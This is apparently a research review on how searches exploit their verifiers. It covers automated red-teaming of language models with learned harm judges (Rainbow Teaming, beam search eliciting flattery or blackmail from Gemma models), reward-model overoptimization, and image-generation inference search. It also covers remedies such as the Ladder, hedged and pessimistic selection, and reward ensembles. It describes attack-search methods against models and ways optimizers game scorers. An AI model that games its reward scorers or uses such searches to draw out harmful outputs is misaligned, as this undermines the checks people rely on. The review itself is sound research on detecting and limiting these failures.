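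## What does red-teaming with learned scorers show?

Developers often test a model by searching for inputs that make it misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. In an automated version, one model writes inputs, the model under test (the target) responds, and a learned scorer rates how harmful each response is. The search keeps the inputs whose responses get the highest ratings and builds on them. Because the search is looking for failures, the scorer errors that it can exploit are false alarms, where a harmless response is marked as harmful and the search reports it as a failure.

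False alarms matter more as the target gets safer. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and the scorer catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. About 69% of its alarms are then false. If better training cuts the share of harmful responses to 0.1%, about 96% of the same scorer's alarms are false.

### How often scorers raise false alarms

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, and between 6% and 19% of those they flagged were harmless. A search guided by the model that caught only 6% would mainly err by pruning attacks that had worked.

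Red-teaming collects responses that are harder to judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but gives the shares as 78% and 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The lowest harm ratings were the most common, which suggests that the counts are right and only about a fifth of the flagged responses were harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance, partly because the researchers used only responses that the first judge had flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals.

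Independent sampling produced some of the most inflated success rates. One method drew up to 10,000 responses per request, with small random changes to the input, and counted a success if the judge flagged any of them. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of all the methods, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. This correction is too harsh when a request has several flagged responses, since only one needs to be genuine.

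The same data weakly suggest that feedback further reduces a judge's ability to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's AUROC was 0.64 when the search had used no judge and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, when a related search had used a judge's feedback. But this result covers only one judge and one target model, and neither human-rated harm nor judge scores rose consistently as the searches went on. Since people rated only flagged responses, the ratings can't show whether later stages produced more flagged responses.

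In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning to test the safeguards of a financial-services system. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes credited an attack because the response did something undesirable but unrelated to the rule under test. The researchers selected 274 credited attacks in which the judge's written reasons suggested such a mismatch. One of them reviewed these attacks and found that all 274 had failed to achieve their goal. Because the researchers selected only cases that already looked mismatched, the count can't show how common the error is.

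A different scorer rejected 223 of these 274 false successes. It also rejected about a third of all the successes that Opus had credited, so some of these rejections may reflect general strictness. Liu and colleagues caution that a scorer's mistake doesn't prove that the attacker learned to cause it. They suggest, but have not tested, that such mistakes could spread because the system may regenerate a goal that has earned undeserved credit.

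### An archive full of false alarms

In one case, a search did move toward its scorer's false alarms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers. The account comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team built the evolutionary search described in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024).

The search fills a grid of 100 cells with inputs, one cell for each combination of harm type and request style. In every round, the system takes a stored input, has a language model rewrite it for another cell, and passes the result to the target. If the target's response is more harmful than its response to the input already in that cell, the new input replaces the old one. The grid keeps the collection varied, and an input that works in one cell can become the starting point for others.

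At first, the team measured "worse" by a classifier's probability that the response was unsafe. The rewriting produced inputs so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier then marked safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with inputs that had not drawn unsafe responses. Once such an input had a score near the maximum, an input that did draw an unsafe response could hardly displace it.

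Samvelyan and colleagues then replaced the score with a comparison. A judge model repeatedly compared the old and new responses, in both orders, and the majority vote determined which was more harmful. They tested this version against a score-based one that used a classifier called Llama Guard as the scorer. The score-based version did better when evaluated with Llama Guard but worse when evaluated with GPT-4, which was not used in the search. A higher proxy score with a lower held-out score is good evidence of exploitation. GPT-4 was also a reasonable stand-in for human raters. On 100 responses, it agreed with them 81% of the time, and they agreed with each other 83% of the time.

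The test does not show that comparing responses fixed the problem, because the judge was also a different model (a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2) and read only the two responses, not the inputs. If the strange inputs confused the classifier, as Samvelyan's account suggests, hiding them from the judge may have helped as much as the comparison did.

The test also doesn't show that feedback found the false alarms sooner than independent sampling would have, because both versions were adaptive. The researchers compared only the version with the comparison judge to a baseline that wrote each input from scratch instead of revising stored ones. The full search had a higher success rate than this baseline when GPT-4 judged the results, so feedback seems to have found more real failures with the comparison judge.

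### Are comparisons harder to exploit?

Unlike a bounded score, a comparison has no ceiling. The classifier's score could not exceed 1, so the score-based search soon stopped updating its archive, while the comparison-based search kept replacing inputs. Coarse scores cause a similar problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same one in 67% of pairs. Asking it to compare responses directly recovered some of the lost ordering.

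Comparisons also cancel errors that both candidates share. If a judge adds 0.3 to the score of every response written in a certain style, the bonus cancels when both responses have that style. It still affects the comparison when only one does, as happens when a search first finds an exploit.

A third possible benefit is that the size of a lead stops mattering. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in reinforcement learning for image generators. With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. They attribute this to the training method, which scores a group of images and divides each image's lead over the average by the group's standard deviation. Eight images with scores spaced evenly from 0.700 to 0.707 produce the same training signal as eight spaced evenly from 0 to 0.7, so trivial differences drive the training. Rewarding each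 image by the share of the others it beats reduced the exploitation.

Their explanation is incomplete, because the new method also divides the win shares by their standard deviation. For evenly spaced scores, the two methods give identical signals if the rankings agree. Win shares reduce the effect of outliers. If one image in eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its signal is about 2.6 under the old method and 1.5 under the new one. But if a reward model consistently prefers slightly darker images, the darker image still wins every time.

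*PrefPO* (2026), which uses pairwise comparisons to improve prompts, offers another explanation. Its method rewrites only the losing prompt in each pair, so exploits may have fewer chances to build on each other. This is a hypothesis, and only a language-model judge measured the exploitation.

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and rewrote the one a judge had liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the two directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. Part of the gap may have the same cause as the ties, because a judge that gives most answers the same score rarely changes its ranking, for good reasons or bad. In another test, the answers were equal in quality,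 so a tie was the correct result. Separate scoring produced ties 85% to 93% of the time, while direct comparison did so at most 7% of the time.

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) reports the reverse for a different kind of manipulation. Adding a fixed phrase of a few tokens greatly raised the scores of answers judged separately but had less effect on comparisons between answers. Comparisons may therefore protect more against odd text, which Samvelyan's team encountered, than against a persuasive style.

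### Beam search through conversations

Some failures appear only after several turns of conversation, so a red-teaming search may have to choose which conversations to continue. Jao and Lampinen (2026) tested beam search for this in *Value Probes*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and tried to bring out one of 18 behaviours, such as flattery or blackmail, in Gemma 3 models of three sizes. At each turn, the search tried two new user messages in each of four conversations and kept four of the eight results. Over 12 turns, this produced 96 replies from the Gemma model.

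They compared several ways of choosing the four survivors. A *value probe* uses the target's internal activations to estimate how strongly the behaviour will appear later. To train it, they gave each point in earlier conversations a value equal to its own judge score plus 0.9 times the value of what followed. A lone score of 1 three turns later therefore counts as 0.73 now. One version of the probe uses the average over the possible continuations, and the other uses the best one. In a third method, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a forecast. As a control, they chose the survivors at random.

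The baseline was Petri, an existing tool in which the model playing the user decides when to continue or go back. Jao and Lampinen stopped each Petri run once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They counted the tokens of the user model and the target separately and used the later stopping point, which favours Petri. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every reply from 0 to 1, and the highest score became the result.

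| Method | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, average-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, best-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Opus forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Most of the gain over Petri came from random choice, which uses no scores and beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on the other two. The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10 over random choice, and all six gains were statistically significant. The Opus forecast did about as well as the probes but needed 288 extra judge calls per search, and its gain of 0.04 on the largest model could be due to chance.

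The random arm isolates the effect of scores, but its conversations share their earlier turns, so it is not best-of-n. A test of independent sampling with the same 96 replies would run eight separate 12-turn conversations and take the highest score.

Comparing peak scores raises a further doubt, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of replies scored. Petri and beam search used equal numbers of tokens but not necessarily equal numbers of scored replies. If the judge's errors were normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, doubling the number of replies would raise the peak by only about 0.03, far less than the gap between the two methods. Rare but large errors would matter more. If the judge wrongly gave a top score to one reply in 100, the chance of at least one such error would be 38% with 48 replies and 62% with 96.

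This problem does not affect the comparison between random and guided choice, since both scored 96 replies. But the probes that guide the choice were trained on judge scores, so they steer towards whatever the judge flags, including any false alarms. Probes can also learn shortcuts. In earlier tests, probes of a different kind, trained on two sets of artificial examples, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on similar examples but roughly chance on others, apparently because they had learned to recognize length or writing style.

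Jao and Lampinen do not report having people or a second judge check the peak scores. Their appendix lists sensible tests of the judge, such as removing the target's replies to see whether the score drops to the minimum, but gives no results. In another experiment, probes trained on conversations with the smallest model guided a search of the newer Gemma 4 31B, and Opus replaced Sonnet as the judge. The guided search reached 0.79 and random choice reached 0.68, so the benefit of guidance does not depend on Sonnet being the final judge. But both judges are Claude models and may share false alarms. People could read the top-scoring replies from the random and guided searches to tell whether guidance found more real failures or only more replies that the judge overrates.

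## When does independent sampling exploit the verifier as fast or faster?

One well-known result in image generation is evidence against the hypothesis. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that independent sampling quickly overfitted to the verifier's bias, and introduced feedback to limit the overfitting.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. With the samplers Ma and colleagues used, the starting noise fully determines the image, so they could find better images by searching for better noise. Their *random search* is best-of-n sampling. It draws many starting noises, generates an image from each and keeps the image with the highest proxy score.

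They also designed two methods that use feedback. *Zero-order search* picks a random noise as a pivot and generates images from several noises at a fixed distance from it. The noise that produced the highest-scoring image becomes the next pivot, and the process repeats. *Search over paths* removes only part of the noise from a few starting points. It then adds several different doses of fresh noise to each, removes slightly more than it added, and keeps the highest-scoring results. It repeats these steps until the images are finished.

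Ma and colleagues first tested these methods on ImageNet's object classes, using a classifier's confidence in the requested class as the proxy score. As random search tried more noises, a standard measure of how recognizable the images are kept improving. But past a certain point, FID, which measures how far a collection of generated images differs from real ones in its average features and their spread, suddenly got worse. They attributed this to the collection covering less of the range of real images, even though individual images looked more realistic.

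A classifier assigns its highest confidence to typical examples, so a search that always picks the husky image with the highest confidence produces many similar images. This counts as overoptimization if true quality includes variety, but it doesn't hurt someone who wants a single picture of a husky.

The two feedback methods kept more variety. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the methods staying near a random starting point, whereas random search covers the whole noise space and can select whatever the verifier overrates. When the researchers let zero-order search take larger steps, it scored higher on recognizability, but its FID began to worsen after about 1,000 model evaluations.

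### Less exploitation or less progress?

The result with larger steps also fits a simpler explanation. Local search may keep more variety only because it has not raised the proxy score as far. Comparing variety at equal proxy scores would help separate the two explanations, but Ma and colleagues plotted variety against compute.

Their experiment with text prompts allows a rough comparison for single images. They ran the image model FLUX.1-dev on 200 prompts and gave each method 2,880 model evaluations, enough for 96 images. They guided the search with three verifiers, one at a time. Aesthetic Score rates visual appeal, CLIPScore rates how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts human preferences. A language model not used in the search then graded the chosen images out of 100. The table gives the gains over a single unselected image.

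| Verifier | Method | Gain in proxy score | Gain in held-out grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | Random | 0.59 | 1.75 |
| Aesthetic Score | Zero-order | 0.54 | 1.61 |
| Aesthetic Score | Paths | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 0.11 | 1.86 |
| CLIPScore | Zero-order | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| CLIPScore | Paths | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | Random | 0.61 | 2.80 |
| ImageReward | Zero-order | 0.53 | 1.93 |
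| ImageReward | Paths | 0.52 | 2.04 |

Random search raised the proxy score most with every verifier, and also raised the held-out grade most. It gained 4.6 points of grade per point of ImageReward, compared with 3.6 for zero-order search and 3.9 for search over paths. With Aesthetic Score, all three gained about 3.0 per point. So random search optimized faster, and quality rose with the score. The one small sign of faster exploitation is that selecting by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68 under random search, but only to 5.72 and 5.71 under the other two. Ma and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences this small may be noise.

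If the proxy score formed a straight slope across the noise space and each neighbour had a correlation of 0.95 with its pivot, zero-order search with two neighbours per round would raise the score by about 3.2 standard deviations over 48 rounds. The best of 96 random draws would raise it by about 2.5. In practice, zero-order search did worse than random sampling, which suggests that the verifier's scores gave it only a weak slope to follow, although a poorly chosen step size could also have held it back.

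*MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce markedly different images from the same prompt, which is a reason to expect a weak slope. This also casts doubt on the locality explanation, since a search that stays close in noise space may still produce very different images.

An independent test also favoured random search. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025) adapted FLUX.1-dev to infrared street scenes and trained a verifier to tell real infrared images from ordinary grey ones. With a budget of 336 model evaluations, or 12 images, random search raised the proxy score from 0.12 to 0.60 and lowered FID from 74.6 to 66.7. Zero-order search reached 0.42 and 69.2. Random search was better even on FID, where it had done poorly on ImageNet. Twelve images may be too few for the loss of variety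 to show. The two methods improved FID by similar amounts per point of proxy score, so they may have been moving along the same curve of FID against proxy score at different speeds.

### Where guided image search pulls ahead

The order reverses with a different kind of generator. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses Infinity-2B, which builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. The paper's beam search tries several versions of each stage, completes an image from each version and scores the finished images. It then keeps the three partial images whose finished versions scored highest and moves on to the next stage.

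The table compares this search with random search when the verifier scored 390 images per prompt under each method.

| Verifier guiding the search | Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single image | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic Score | Random | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Aesthetic Score | Beam | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
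| CLIPScore | Beam | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | Random | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| ImageReward | Beam | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |

*Flash-BoN* (2026) warns that results look artificially strong when the same metric selects and evaluates the images. Excluding scores that guided the search leaves six comparisons. Beam search did better in five and tied in the sixth, using 2,730 model evaluations against 5,070.

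Both methods exploited the aesthetic verifier, since both lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67, but beam search's aesthetic gain was 50% larger. Here feedback made the search faster without making it more likely to exploit the verifier's errors, at least as far as these other scores can detect.

Riise and colleagues attribute the search's advantage to the discrete tokens from which Infinity builds its images, which let the search drop weak branches early and reuse earlier computation. Reuse explains why the search needs less computation, but not why it scores higher with the same number of images. A more likely reason for the higher score is that images with the same coarse stages share a layout, so a revision keeps much of what made its parent score well. The search can then raise the score step by step, which noise space does not seem to allow.

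Guided search can also work in diffusion models if it is less local. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, searched the noise added at every sampling step, not only the starting noise. Their method draws about 40% of its candidates from scratch and the rest near the current best. On ImageNet classes, it raised a classifier's average confidence to 0.99, compared with 0.63 for a purely local search using the same compute. They compared both with best-of-4, which used a twentieth of the compute, so the main results do not show whether best-of-80 would have done as well. They also state that searches of this kind avoid the loss of variety, but they measured only single images, and Ma and colleagues had observed that loss in a search without gradients or training.

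### Reinforcement learning per nat

The older counterexample comes from language models. Gao and colleagues optimized against their proxy reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, by both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. For each method, they fitted a curve to the score from the larger "gold" model, with d as the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β·d)

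reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β·log d)

Each method has its own α and β. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

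The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which can be much further out. The table uses invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n, and α = 0.4 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence, in nats | Samples best-of-n needs | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
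| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.03 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats and has lost its entire gain by 25 nats. Reinforcement learning peaks at about 106 nats, with a gold score of 1.24. Gao and colleagues' actual curves also show reinforcement learning optimizing and overoptimizing more slowly per nat than best-of-n. If the hypothesis is about exploitation per nat, their result contradicts it.

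But best-of-n is bound to look fast on this measure. If proxy scores are normal with standard deviation σ, no method with a divergence of K nats can raise the average score by more than σ√(2K). At 5.9 nats the limit is 3.44σ, and best-of-1,000 already gains 3.24σ. No adaptive method could beat it by more than about 6% at the same divergence, and any method that also changes things unrelated to the score will fall behind. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that other researchers also found that best-of-n often beats reinforcement learning on win rate for a given KL divergence.

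At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score later peaked higher. This also weakens the hypothesis, because feedback caused no clear extra harm for a given gain in proxy score.

The hypothesis remains open if speed is measured by the number of candidates sampled. Best-of-n needs exponentially more samples to move further from the original model, whereas the divergence under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning can therefore reach distances that are impractical for best-of-n. It also trains the model on its samples, so the model can afterwards produce an exploit in a single attempt. Gao and colleagues did not compare how many samples each method needed before quality fell, which is the most relevant comparison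 for someone with a fixed budget.

The larger study by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied M, the number of comparisons used to train each proxy, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), so 500 times as much data raised it only modestly. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992 for √(log M).

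Aouad and colleagues found the same growth when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. They reweighted the same 8,192 independent answers by proxy score instead of training a model, so the scores did not influence which answers the generator wrote. The result shows that two ways of selecting from independent samples behave alike, but it does not test the effect of feedback.

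Their theory also does not explain why gold scores fall. They prove that a policy cannot gain more than a constant times √(min(log M, K)), which implies that extra divergence eventually stops helping. Their proof that this rate is achievable uses a proxy score that is the best possible estimate of true quality given the comparisons. With such a proxy, average true quality always equals the average proxy score, so optimizing harder never lowers true quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from real reward models being worse estimates than this.

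Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result in image models. Training runs with and without such a penalty exploited the reward in similar ways once they reached similar rewards, and the penalty mainly changed how long they took to reach them.

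### A blind spot among common answers

An exact example by Wahi shows that the comparison between independent sampling and adaptive search depends heavily on which answers the verifier overrates. In the example, a generator can give five answers, and two flawed verifiers score them.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
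| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Verifier A overrates the two rarest answers. Verifier B overrates the most common one, which is worthless.

Wahi compares best-of-n with two stand-ins for other methods. The first, flexible optimization, represents training the model. It multiplies each answer's probability by e^(λ × score), with λ up to 20, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The second represents changing a prompt and can shift probability only along one fixed direction. It multiplies the probabilities by e^(t × f), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the five answers and t can be anything from −2 to 2. The table applies each method to both verifiers.

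| Method | Proxy score, A | True quality, A | Proxy score, B | True quality, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Flexible, λ = 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Prompt, widest range | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

With verifier A, the true quality of independent sampling peaks at 0.68 with eight samples, which are enough to find answer c without often drawing d or e. Flexible optimization peaks at almost the same level, 0.67, before it also shifts to the overrated answers. Best-of-50 has the same proxy score as flexible optimization at λ = 20, and both have a true quality of 0.40. The prompt method does less harm at its limit only because it cannot move far enough to concentrate on answer e.

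With verifier B, half of all draws land in the blind spot, so best-of-n lowers true quality from the second sample onwards. It also does more harm than flexible optimization at similar proxy scores. Best-of-4 has a proxy score of 0.892 and a true quality of 0.051, while flexible optimization at λ = 20 has a proxy score of 0.895 and a true quality of 0.095. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it picks the worthless answer a over the excellent answer c whenever it draws both, even though their scores differ by just 0.05. Flexible optimization takes the size of that difference into account, so it returns c more often.

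These calculations show that independent sampling can be the worse method even when both methods have raised the proxy score equally. They cover only the final distributions and don't model a search that has to discover the scores, so they can't show how many fewer candidates a search would need with feedback.

### Reach, location and slope

Adaptive search can exploit verifier errors on outputs that best-of-n would almost never draw. When Ramesh and Mardani rewarded images for brightness or for compressing to a small file, their search sometimes produced an entirely white image or one of a single colour if its steps were large enough. They explain that large steps can lead to noise unlike anything the sampler would normally draw, where the image no longer follows the prompt. Smaller steps prevented these failures.

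Greater reach is dangerous only if it leads towards the verifier's errors. Wahi gives a second example with three equally likely answers, all worthless, of which the verifier overrates only the second. One method can move 0.28 nats from the generator, but only by making the first answer more common, so the overrated answer appears less often. Another can move only 0.013 nats, but it exploits the verifier more because it raises the second answer's share from 33% to 40%.

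How much feedback can speed up the search also depends on where the blind spot lies. If half of all answers fall in it, independent sampling exploits it within a few draws, and no search can be much faster. Feedback can save many draws only if answers rarely fall in the blind spot and the scores rise on the way to it, as in the earlier examples with cues.

Following the reward model's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, can raise the score without making the image look better to a person. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examined a method that does this. With more steps, the method added unnatural fine-grained patterns that raised the score, even though it included a term meant to keep the noise realistic. Zero-order search has to find such a direction by trial and error, from a few neighbours at a time. Yet when Ma and colleagues used gradients on ImageNet and rescaled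 the noise to its normal size after each step, the search improved faster at first but gained no significant advantage over zero-order search as compute grew.

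## How can a search depend less on one verifier's errors?

Most of the searches described so far relied on one verifier from start to finish, so a single flaw could influence every choice. A search can depend less on that verifier if it receives fewer of the scores, selects less aggressively on them or also uses other verifiers, or if someone repairs the verifier between rounds. Researchers have tested most of these remedies with some form of adaptive search. Hedged and pessimistic selection, two ways of selecting less aggressively, have so far been tested only on independent samples.

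### Showing the search fewer scores

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to protect the labels behind a competition leaderboard. The organizer picks a step size η. If a new submission beats the best reported score by more than η, the Ladder reports its score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, so the participant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

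Reporting a score only when it sets a new best defeats the boosting attack, which relies on knowing which random lists of labels got more than half right. Blum and Hardt's attacker combines only the lists that set a new best, since the attacker learns nothing from the others. Only about log k of k random lists set a new best, so the attacker has few to combine.

The proof counts the possible histories of a search, as in the earlier argument about yes-or-no replies. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most 1/η times. To describe a whole history, it is enough to list when those improvements happened and what the new scores were, so there are far fewer than 2^k histories. With a good choice of η, and leaving out constants, the error in the best reported score after k submissions on n labels is at most

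(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow like √(k/n). No leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

The guarantee is loose for small test sets. With 4,000 labels, Blum and Hardt's full formula bounds the error at about 22 percentage points after 1,000 submissions, twice what the boosting attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The bound grows slowly, reaching only about 26 points after a million submissions. Their simulation used a version of the Ladder that needs no tuning, because it sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between two submissions. Its error stayed within what luck alone would produce among k random lists.

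They also replayed the submissions from the photo competition through the Ladder and got nearly the same ranking. But the participants had responded to the ordinary leaderboard, so the replay can't show how well they would have done with less feedback.

Like the other results about holdout sets, the guarantee doesn't carry over to learned verifiers, because it doesn't cover systematic errors. Wahi's preamble raised the judge's pass rate by 57 points, which would exceed any sensible margin. A margin can still help if exploiting the verifier's flaws raises the score less per step than honest improvements do. In the earlier example, where each honest cue added 2 proxy points and each spurious one added 1, a margin of 1.5 would stop the steepest-ascent search at its peak true quality. But if each spurious cue added 3 points and the margin were 2.5, the search would add only spurious cues.

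*DualEvolve* (2026), a search for better recommendation systems, uses a similar margin. It replaces its reference design only if the score improves by more than a preset amount, and it looks for a structurally different design after several failures. Unlike a participant facing the Ladder, the search also reads each candidate's logs, which include the candidate's gain over the reference, so the margin doesn't limit what it learns from rejected candidates.

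### Selecting less aggressively

The simplest way to reduce optimization pressure on a verifier is to stop the search early, but you can't tell from the proxy score when true quality starts to fall. Stopping too soon also gives up further gains. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) rechecked evolved agents from several stages of each run and found that scores rose at every stage. In one run on PaperFindingBench, the leading agent scored 0.42 after six iterations and the final one scored 0.47.

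Khalaf and colleagues propose "hedging", or tuning how strongly a method relies on the proxy score. They tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice ignores the scores, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. They also tune best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random number of samples. It closely matches the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence, and has only one setting to tune.

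The tuning algorithm HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, which could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. It looks for the selection strength at which a small increase would no longer change average true quality. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which proxy score and true quality have zero covariance among the answers the method picks. Below that λ, picks with higher proxy scores are still better on average, so increasing λ raises average true quality.

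In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy score equal to true quality except among the top 5% of answers, where they reversed the relationship. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. With small trained reward models, hedging also reached the peak in true quality when there was one. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0.

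HedgeTune relies on the theorem that true quality changes direction at most once. In the earlier counterexample, the slope is also zero at the low point near 2,000 samples, so the algorithm could return that setting instead of the peak. Average true quality is therefore worth checking at whatever setting it finds. The calibration answers must also include examples of the flaw. If a flaw affects one answer in 1,000, a set of 500 answers has about a 61% chance of missing it. Adaptive search makes this problem worse because it moves towards answers that were rare or absent in the calibration set.

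*Pessimistic selection*, from Huang and colleagues, limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. It multiplies the generator's probability for each answer by

max(0, score − λ) / β

Here β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is a cutoff that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The method estimates λ from n sampled answers, then draws fresh answers and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. Like the backtracking walk, it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring answer.

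Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the verifier scores the rest correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.02, the cutoff is about 0.8, and even a perfect score makes an answer only about ten times as likely to be picked as it would be at random. Worthless answers make up 1% of the picks, and average true quality stays at about 0.92 however many more samples the method draws after the first hundred or so. Best-of-n peaks slightly higher, at 0.94 with about 31 samples, but falls to 0.90 at 100 and 0.37 at 1,000.

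Huang and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants, the shortfall in true quality compared with the ideal policy is at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

C and ε² have the same meaning as in their bound for best-of-n. The best β is ε/√C, which reduces the expression to the order of √(C·ε²). They prove that no method can guarantee a better order. Best-of-n guarantees only about (C·ε²)^(1/3), even with the ideal n. For C = 10 and ε² = 0.001, the two expressions equal 0.10 and about 0.22.

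C and ε are usually unknown, so someone still has to tune β using answers of known quality. But unlike n in best-of-n, β doesn't depend on the compute budget. Once β is set, more samples can't push the loss above the bound. In an experiment on GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell with more samples, while pessimistic selection's accuracy did not fall.

The protection would be much weaker in a tree search that applied the same rule at every step, because the tenfold increases would multiply.

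### Adding verifiers

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, so one model's mistake doesn't necessarily decide the outcome. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

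Suppose four models give an exploit 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.2, while all five give an honest answer 0.75. The exploit has the higher average, 0.76 to 0.75, but the honest answer ranks first if each answer is judged by its lowest score, 0.75 to 0.2. The honest answer also ranks first if half the variance is subtracted from each average, because this lowers the exploit to 0.72. That variance penalty was the one that worked best for Coste and colleagues under best-of-n.

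With a quarter of the training labels wrong, best-of-n with averaged scores still overoptimized, but the other two rules for combining scores showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples. Under reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimization, and they eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty on KL divergence. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered final quality. Some reinforcement learning runs passed 150 nats of KL divergence from the original model, while best-of-n reached only about 8.4, so these results may not mean that adaptive search is inherently harder to defend against.

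An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members share, and Iyengar's eight judges often accepted the same wrong answers.

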